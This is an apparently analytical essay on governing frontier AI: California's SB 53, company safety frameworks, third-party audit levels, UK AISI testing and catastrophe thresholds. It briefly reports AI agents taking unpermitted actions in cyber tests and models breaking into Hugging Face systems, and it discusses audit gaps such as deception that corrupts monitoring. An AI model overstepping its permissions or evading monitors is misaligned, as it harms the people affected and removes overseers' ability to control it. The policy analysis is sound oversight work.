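An early dispute under SB 53 was partly about the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported the group's view that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed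 to enforcing the state's laws. The published framework gave the group a specific promise to cite, though clearer wording would have strengthened its case.

### Competing frameworks

Nobody yet knows the best way to test these models. If companies try different methods and publish them, they can copy what works from one another, but a single compulsory method would end this experimentation. In its comments on the draft of California's expert report, Anthropic argued that transparency leads companies into "positive-sum competitions with one another".

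This is a reason to leave test conditions open for some time, and perhaps to let companies add risk categories. But people can only choose the better method if they can compare results, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a lack of technical standards makes this difficult. Companies can also copy each other's lax practices, and OpenAI's framework leaves room for this with its clause on competitors' weaker safeguards. A public minimum would limit such copying, and companies could still compete to exceed it.

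### What the companies now ask for

By June 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was asking governments to rely on frameworks alone. Anthropic (2026) wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" in a proposal for independent evaluation and for ways to block or deter dangerous releases. It had supported the state transparency laws, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* it said AI was advancing too fast for transparency to be enough.

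In its blueprint, OpenAI accepts that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules", but it would let developers decide whether to release their models. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI wants to avoid a "single institutional gatekeeper" and to let companies keep improving their products through frequent releases. Khan sees legitimate value in not placing one government censor between a company and the public, but she objects that the system would restrain companies least when CAISI was busiest.

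OpenAI has also applied the argument from expertise to the states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with more resources and access to classified systems. This version of the argument relies partly on the government's own expertise.

### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

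The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on companies' staff in a similar way. It must certify each new type of airliner, but the law lets it delegate much of the work. Boeing employees review designs and test results on the agency's behalf, and can find that a part complies with federal rules. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The FAA delegates because manufacturers have the specialists and because there is so much to check. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself.

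Elwell was testifying after two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 found that four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and that none told the agency.

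Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing's staff knew the aircraft best, as the argument from expertise would predict, but the FAA failed to benefit because some of the most important knowledge stayed inside the company.

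Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and prohibits companies from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate its findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

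Congress kept the delegation system. An official review committee had concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and should be reformed rather than abolished, and the FAA still had far too few staff to replace it. Even with the new protections, an expert panel required by the act found in February 2024 that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against these employees, for instance through decisions about pay.

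The FAA, not Boeing, decided how safe an airliner had to be. Under federal rules, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The precedent therefore supports using a developer's test conditions and results under close supervision, but not letting the developer set the limit. Even when a limit is public, a company can weaken it by how it classifies a failure. Boeing rated an MCAS failure "major" and so avoided the strictest requirement, much as Heron's developer did with the toxin attack.

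The FAA's workload argument is much weaker for AI. Khan counts roughly five leading developers, few enough for government staff to assess their models directly. However, the government would have to compete with those companies to hire the staff.

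## Two alternatives: independent audits and limits set by public bodies

Boeing's staff checked much of the company's own work on its aircraft, but the FAA decided how safe an airliner had to be. American state laws on AI mostly leave both the safety standard and the checking to the developer. A government can instead have outsiders verify the developer's claims against the developer's own standard, or it can have a public body set the standard and run or commission the tests. Outside verification helps when a company's claims are wrong, but it does little about a company that makes only true claims and still tolerates too much risk.

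### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what thorough verification would involve. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a market for audits. However, the paper specifies what each kind of audit would miss.

Their auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They judge that the leading companies' policies fully cover only theft and tampering. The scheme counts large-scale disinformation as misuse, so an auditor following it would ask Heron's developer about mass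 manipulation, which the developer never listed.

An auditor can assess a product correctly but still misjudge the company behind it, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". The company may keep a riskier version of the model for its own researchers or a single customer, or loosen a filter the week after the audit. It may also guard the public product well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) poorly protected, so that a thief could run it without any filter. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were under test at the time, so an auditor who examined only released products could easily have missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

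### Four levels of assurance

An audit proves less the more the auditor has to rely on the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, from the outside, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
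| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
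| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware and the premises at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor could switch off Heron's filter, put private test questions to several versions of the model and interview a few senior people. The auditor might then report that three weeks of testing had found no evidence of a dangerous ability, but would still accept most of the company's account, including its description of how it trained Heron.

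An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They could repeat some of the company's tests, read the record of the safety committee's request for another month, and confirm that the Heron on sale is the one staff tested. These checks would expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditor would still have to assume that the company was not actively lying and that the parts they did not check resembled the parts they did.

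AAL-3 makes most lying difficult because the auditor watches training runs and release decisions as they happen. If the developer secretly trained a large second model without safeguards, the auditor would probably discover it from the computing records. AAL-4 is meant to guard against a company with the determination and resources to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would carry out unannounced inspections and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4, for example, to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

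At the end of 2025, audits had barely reached the first level, AAL-1. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon.

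For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every developer whose models are no more than about a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leaders, which might mean any company that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. An auditor who is refused access without a good reason should draw an adverse conclusion. Findings should lapse when the facts behind them change, such as when the company connects its model to a new tool. They want governments to require audits when buying AI systems, and to approve the standards of a new body that would supervise the auditors.

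Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to independent audits. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Competent auditors may be harder to find, and Brundage and colleagues list expanding the profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent problems.

### A true report on a weak promise

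One model conclusion for an AAL-2 audit is that the auditor reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that it had followed its own release procedure. Heron's developer might well receive this conclusion. The auditor would rerun the 100 laboratory questions and get the same 52 correct answers and 12 refusals. It would also find that the filter works as described and that the company does ban accounts after ten suspicious requests. Yet Heron might help someone kill 200 people with a known toxin, because the company's severity scale starts at 1,000 deaths. An AAL-4 audit against the same criteria would only increase confidence that the company had followed them.

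Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem, writing that audits require "a meaningful set of safety and security standards" and strong incentives to comply. They would measure companies against regulations, the industry's best practices and the companies' own policies. However, developers can shape all three. They write their own policies, California and New York let them choose their own capability thresholds, and developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, one source of the emerging industry standards.

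The auditor could fill the gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. A good auditor might find the internal memo about the toxin and report that a scale starting at 1,000 deaths is too lenient. But the developer could then reasonably question a private firm's authority to decide that 200 deaths is too many.

### Accepting a risk on other people's behalf

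The case for public limits starts from the fact that no test can establish whether the three attacks in 1,000 that Heron's filter let through are few enough. If Heron did help cause a disaster, most of the victims would probably be neither customers nor shareholders of its developer. They could not have refused the risk by taking their business elsewhere, but they can influence public limits by voting.

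In November 2026, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with scientists advising.

The democratic case for public limits is about who sets them, and an elected government may set a lax limit. It may also keep the limit secret, as with the NSA's threshold for cyber capabilities, and voters cannot judge a limit they don't know. The case therefore holds only for limits that the government publishes, even if it keeps the test questions secret. The case is also harder to make across borders, since people in Britain have no vote on a limit set in Washington, though a dangerous American model could harm them just as much.

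At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that they had a role in setting thresholds for severe AI risks. But two years later, the Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and the first was that the country had no definitions of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds.

### One scale for every company

A public body could also make all developers score their tests the same way. Suppose a rival of Heron's developer has an equally capable model, Egret, and gives it the same 100 questions. Egret also answers 52 correctly and refuses 12. Heron's developer counts refusals as correct, reports 64 and adds a filter, while Egret's developer counts them as wrong, reports 52 and releases the model without a filter. Anyone comparing the published scores would think Egret was the safer model, but its score is lower only because its developer was less careful in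 counting refusals.

Low spending on tests can mislead in the same way. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warned that people should always read estimates of a model's cyber risk alongside the computing budget used to produce them, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Without a common budget, a developer can make its model look safer by spending less on tests.

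An evaluator that applies the same tests to every developer's models can also answer questions that no single company's report can. The AI Security Institute compared models that anyone can download with the leading companies' closed models. It found that two recent Chinese downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments need a figure like this to judge how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

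A private auditor with several clients could make comparisons too, and Brundage and colleagues list this as a benefit of auditing. But if each audit firm uses its own method, the results will be no easier to compare than the companies' own. Someone has to choose a common scale, and a public body has the better claim to do so. The drawback of a single compulsory test is that any flaw in it affects every model at once, and developers may learn to train for it. A government could reduce these risks by fixing the limit and a core of shared tests while letting companies and evaluators add others.

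### The British example

UK AISI is the best example of how testing by a public body works in practice. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is a directorate of the ministry responsible for science, and its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced AI systems are. It is not a regulator, so it cannot impose a threshold on a company or stop a release.

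The AI Security Institute chooses its own subjects. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, lists the misuse of chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, models' ability to act on their own, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society, including how far a model can manipulate people's beliefs. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from its framework, but the institute kept studying it and published a large study on it in the journal *Science*. A public evaluator with no product to release can keep working on a danger after a developer has taken it off its list.

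The institute gets access by agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and others let it test models, often before release, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In return, the institute tells the companies about weaknesses they can fix before customers or criminals find them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

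The institute publishes some of its work, including research, evaluations of individual models and a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, and ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reported that this had drawn interest from other governments. The institute also disclosed that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 actions without permission in 122 of its cyber test runs over four days in July 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute found no resulting harm in the real world.

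In its first year, the institute considered the science "too nascent" for an evaluator to certify a system as safe. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the trends report as an account of what models can do in controlled tests, not as an assessment of today's real-world risks. A regulator that had to approve each model would need firmer conclusions than these, or a rule for how to decide without them.

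### Expertise, speed and political pressure

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments should do most of the auditing themselves. They argue that most governments struggle to recruit and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model. They want private firms to do the work under public supervision, partly so that no single institution holds all the power over AI oversight.

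UK AISI shows that a government can assemble a strong team. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has attracted top technical people although it pays less than private companies, and evaluators elsewhere, including in the United States, use its testing software, Inspect. But they warn against overstretching its technical staff. Testing selected models is a smaller job than examining every developer's security, computing records and internal decisions, as an AAL-3 auditor would. The shortage of experts is a better argument against having the government do all the work itself than against having it set the limits. The government could hire outsiders for some of the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help define requirements for private evaluators, which Britain's national accreditation service could then certify.

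Slowness is a weaker objection to public testing than to public lawmaking. In its first year, the institute aimed to finish and report on a light round of automated tests within one to two weeks. Worrying results would lead to closer manual testing and then, if necessary, to expert attacks and studies with human participants, which could take several weeks. A company can fit that into a release schedule if it hands over the model early enough. Parliament has been much slower. Three years after the institute opened, Britain still had no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

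Political pressure is harder to prevent through institutional design. The institute belongs to a ministry, and its ministers want things other than safety from AI companies. So far this has not kept it from giving unwelcome advice. In a letter of 29 November 2026, the institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the Commons committee's chair (Byrne, 2026), includes the exchange in which Burnham read from the letter. The institute also warned in the letter of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham made the letter public, but another prime minister might not have, and people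 outside the government might then not have known about it.

### Access that a company can withdraw

The most damaging pressure on the institute came from another government. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) noted that the institute had never before been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official's reason: "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure first.

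The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. That matches the time between the two newspaper reports, but Anthropic had already left the institute out at least two weeks before the first report.

The institute had no legal power to insist. The Commons committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It listed gaps that Britain should fill, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and halt their deployment. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation.

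In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a testing law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his argument that most of the leading models come from the United States and China, so a law that applied only in Britain could leave the country without access to them. Britain would still depend on developers' decisions, since a developer that can now keep a model from the institute while selling it to British customers could respond to a law by keeping it from both.

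It is uncertain whether companies would give up the British market over a few weeks of testing, and Reynolds' worry applies less to larger markets. The European Commission can already demand access to models, and the US government has jurisdiction over most of the leading Western developers. Burnham's own solution is for the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. Private auditors would face the same problem, because the White House made its request to the companies and could as easily ask them to shut out a foreign audit firm.

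### Five questions of fact

A government could combine public limits with private auditors and some of the developers' own tests. How much it should leave to each depends partly on values, such as who may accept a risk for others. It also depends on five questions of fact:

1. *Categories.* Do developers' lists of risks and severity scales leave out serious harms that a public body would include? If they hardly differ, it matters less who writes them.
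2. *Tests.* Can a developer's own tests show how dangerous a model is reliably enough to justify a release?
3. *Selection and pay.* Do evaluators reach more favourable conclusions when the developer chooses and pays them? An independent audit is worth much less if they do.
4. *Publication.* Do developers use their control over access and reports to keep bad news from the public?
5. *Effect on release.* Do companies delay, change or withhold models because of what outsiders find, or does that take an official with the power to stop them?

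## Whether it matters who draws the risk categories and severity scales

It matters whose list a law uses, mainly because developers and governments disagree about how much harm is catastrophic. They come fairly close to agreeing on the dangers themselves. Most lists include biological weapons and hacking, and the clearest disagreement is about manipulation. Neither developers nor legislators include most of the harm that AI does a little at a time.

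### Four developers' lists

The table compares Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI has a row for each of its two frameworks. Anthropic's second row shows what the company wanted Congress to regulate. That row combines the four categories in Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal, as Quartz (2026) listed them, with the figures in its draft bill of October. The rows for Google DeepMind and Meta give the 2025 versions of their frameworks, which the companies may have revised since.

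| Developer and document | Risks covered | How much harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident |
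| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0, February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Catastrophic damage; for novel weapons, damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| Anthropic, proposals for a federal law (June and October 2026) | Biological weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; loss of control; AI-accelerated AI development | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
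| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025) | CBRN threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misaligned models | "Severe" harm, with no figure |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cybersecurity | Large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harm, with no figure |

Meta had the shortest list of risk categories, with no threshold for models that speed up AI research or escape human control. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research, and the 2026 version added sabotage.

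OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation in 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, citing its research on how AI systems manipulate people. OpenAI later returned to manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice, and the Code names manipulation as a risk. OpenAI described capability tiers for the other three categories in that framework but not for manipulation. It called its approach to manipulation exploratory and argued that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

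That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, which monitors can spot as a pattern across many accounts, but it is a poor reason to skip testing entirely, since UK AISI has shown that persuasion can be studied. The EU's AI Office may eventually have to decide whether monitoring alone satisfies the Code. In this case, a company restored a category to its framework because of a public list, but the category still has no usable threshold.

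OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the 2025 revision as a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most" and said that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards. The revision also loosened a limit on releases. OpenAI had previously said, according to Fortune (2025), that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It can now release a model rated High if safeguards are in place. Some experts praised the clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

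The severity figures differ much more than the categories do. An attack that destroyed $50 billion of property would cause fifty times the damage set as California's limit, but less than the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because the older one reflects the company's own evolving practices.

The lower figure has not brought lower capability thresholds at OpenAI, even though a model needs less ability to help kill 50 people than to help kill thousands. For hacking and biology, the second and third tiers in the new framework closely match the High and Critical levels in the old one, including the comparison with the tools of 2021.

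Suppose Heron's developer lowered its severity scale from 1,000 deaths to 50 but kept its threshold of "meaningful help to a novice" and its 100 laboratory questions. Heron would still score 52. The company's list would now include the toxin attack that could kill 200 people, but the score would not measure that risk unless someone wrote questions about toxins. So a government that changes only the severity figure may change very little.

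OpenAI's figure also differs slightly from the statute's because California counts people killed or seriously injured, while the figure in OpenAI's new framework covers only deaths. An attack that blinded 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI's broader phrase "severe harm" might still cover it.

### What twelve frameworks leave open

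Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave supporting quotations and a suggestion for improvement with each score.

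Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who governs the process. A company that combined the best practices found anywhere in the industry would score 47% for identification, 39% for analysis, 54% for treatment and 75% for governance. These scores average 54%, the same as the overall ceiling, which suggests that the groups are weighted equally. The median company scored between 16% and 21% in every group.

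Two of the gaps matter for who should write the lists. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, because their frameworks focus on fixed categories such as CBRN weapons and hacking. Every company scored below 25% on defining its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept, expressed as both a probability and a severity. Heron's developer has a severity scale, but it has never said what probability of catastrophe it would accept, such as one in a hundred or one in a million.

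If a company doesn't state how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders can only infer this from the safeguards it chooses, and they have trouble noticing when it starts to accept more. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development. Where companies should have safeguards against loss of control, they mostly describe research plans. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

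These grades assess the companies' written frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a careful one with a vague framework. The graders looked for commitments but did not judge their quality. Some of them had also helped write the model of good risk management they used as the standard. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, and the new versions might score differently.

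The study still gives a government a good reason not to adopt any single company's list as it stands. But writing the list into a statute would not solve the problem of unknown risks. California's legislature also named fixed categories, and it will have to pass a new law to add one. The EU's Code handles this better because it requires developers to look for further risks.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

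When an Assembly committee first analysed California's SB 53, the bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly. By a later Assembly analysis, the number of people had fallen to 50, but the damage figure had not changed. The act as passed, California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the harm to arise "from a single incident".

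The threshold of 50 could not have come from an experiment. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, describes such thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. He thinks the balance of power has shifted since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and that legislators should reconsider them.

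A clear figure at least gives both sides something to argue about. In her commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan complained that the rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability in OpenAI's blueprint all depend on "severe risk", a term OpenAI left undefined.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, reuses California's figure for a different purpose. SB 53 uses the figure to determine which risks a company must assess and write about, while the draft would use it to help determine when the government may stop a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

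Besides meeting the figure, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). That leaves out the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in California's definition, as well as AI-accelerated AI development, which Anthropic had included in its June proposal as a ground for blocking a model.

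The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the draft as requiring the court to decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

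For Heron, the word "imminent" could matter more than the number. An attack that kills 200 people is well above 50, and if the toxin came from a living organism, it might count as a biological weapon. But if nobody knows of a group planning such an attack, Heron's developer could argue that the danger isn't imminent, and that might remain true until someone began preparing one. By then the attacker might already have Heron's instructions. The FRONTIER Act has the same condition but doesn't require the Secretary of Commerce to go to court first.

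Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He pointed out that the figure came from California law and would not free companies from liability. According to Stanciuc, the draft would bar other agencies and officials from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace national security powers or export controls. He wanted courts to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws.

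Cimino's worry about abuse is legitimate, given the export controls on Anthropic's own models in June. Hashim, who calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, credits it with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Even so, California's figure can have a different effect in a different kind of law. If the figure is too high in a reporting law, officials learn less about smaller dangers, but in a law on blocking models, they may be unable to act under that law even when they know all about a danger.

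### Ten thousand small losses

Suppose that 10,000 small businesses use an accounting assistant built on Heron, and that over a year it makes similar mistakes that cost each business $200,000. The losses total $2 billion, twice California's limit. But if the law counts each business's loss as a separate incident, none of them is large enough to qualify as catastrophic.

A lawyer might argue that the losses were a single incident because one faulty update caused them all. That probably wouldn't be enough, since bad accounting isn't a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime or an escape from human control. The same gap exists for deaths. If a chatbot's medical advice killed one person a week, 52 people would die in a year without any incident coming near the limit.

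Kalkar and colleagues' main complaint about current plans for independent verification organizations is that tying these bodies to catastrophic risk favours "a developer-defined evaluation agenda" over harms that already occur and are more common. They have some evidence of the developers' influence, since Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other leading companies already did. A list of risks written by a legislature can therefore still follow the industry's priorities.

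Outside evaluators may not correct for this. Kalkar and colleagues cite other researchers who observe that evaluators and company staff often move in the same circles and think alike about the risks of AI. Kalkar and colleagues are themselves affiliated with organisations concerned with AI evaluation, which could benefit from a wider remit, but that does not reduce the accounting losses.

They also object that tests of a model provide too little information about the setting in which people use it. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use may need independent verification. They think lawmakers should decide which uses need it, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how independently the system acts and how easily people can contest its decisions. The finding should apply only to the version and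 use that were verified. For Heron, a test of the accounting assistant would provide no information about its use in a hospital.

Connecticut has taken a step in this direction. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a May 2026 law set up a pilot in which up to five verification organisations will assess AI systems against the state's own standards of risk and harm. Companies take part voluntarily.

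The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that badly designed outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". But its example, a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, shows that a law about a common harm can also fail. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

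Defenders of separate rules for catastrophes can reasonably reply that, as Stelling and colleagues argue, some AI disasters could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from the first one. Aviation, by contrast, became safe partly because investigators learned from each crash. The developer of the accounting assistant also has thousands of chances to notice the problem. It can correct the software after the first fifty complaints, and courts can make it compensate the businesses. Courts cannot compensate people who have died, and a company that caused $100 billion in damage might go bankrupt before it paid.

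Comparing average losses would not always favour this priority. A 1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, half the cost of the accounting errors. The main argument for special rules is that some harms are permanent, which a figure in deaths or dollars captures badly. Flooded warehouses worth a billion dollars can be rebuilt, but a new virus might be impossible to eradicate even if it had killed only ten people.

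The other half of the reply is that existing law covers the rest. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophes rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy. States have other laws for many of those problems, and Anthropic's draft would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

This is a sound reason not to put every harm into one statute, but it holds only if victims can use the other laws. A rejected job applicant may not know that an AI system screened her, and the owner of a small business cannot easily show that Heron caused the loss. Kalkar and colleagues point out that even companies that use AI tools rarely have the developer's information about those tools. They would require developers to share it, under security rules, with evaluators of the finished systems.

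Different people should write the two kinds of rule. Heron's developer can help to draw up a list of catastrophic abilities, as long as someone else can add to the list and set the severity figure. It knows much less about the harm a mistake can do in a hospital or a hiring department. The people who run or depend on those places know more, but a framework that covers only the model gives them no part in deciding which harms count.

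## Whether a developer's tests can carry a release decision

A developer's tests can justify a release when the testers have tried hard to bring out the model's best performance and the result is still far below the limit. Tests are much less useful near the limit, where a change in test conditions can move the result across it. Somebody then has to decide based on ambiguous evidence, and further testing may not help. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, when it tried to establish whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research.

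### How test conditions change a score

UK AISI's simulated network attacks showed that a small token budget can make a model look safer than it is. A small number of attempts can have the same effect. Suppose Heron succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a well-defended network. A tester who runs it once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. To choose a realistic number of attempts, the developer has to guess how much money and patience an attacker would have.

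Companies also keep adjusting a model while they test it. If Heron's developer tests a version from May and releases one from June, the extra month of training may have made Heron better at virology or less likely to refuse. Written assessments go out of date too. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July, including one it had not released. An outside review of the report's section on automated research came out in November, nearly four months after that date.

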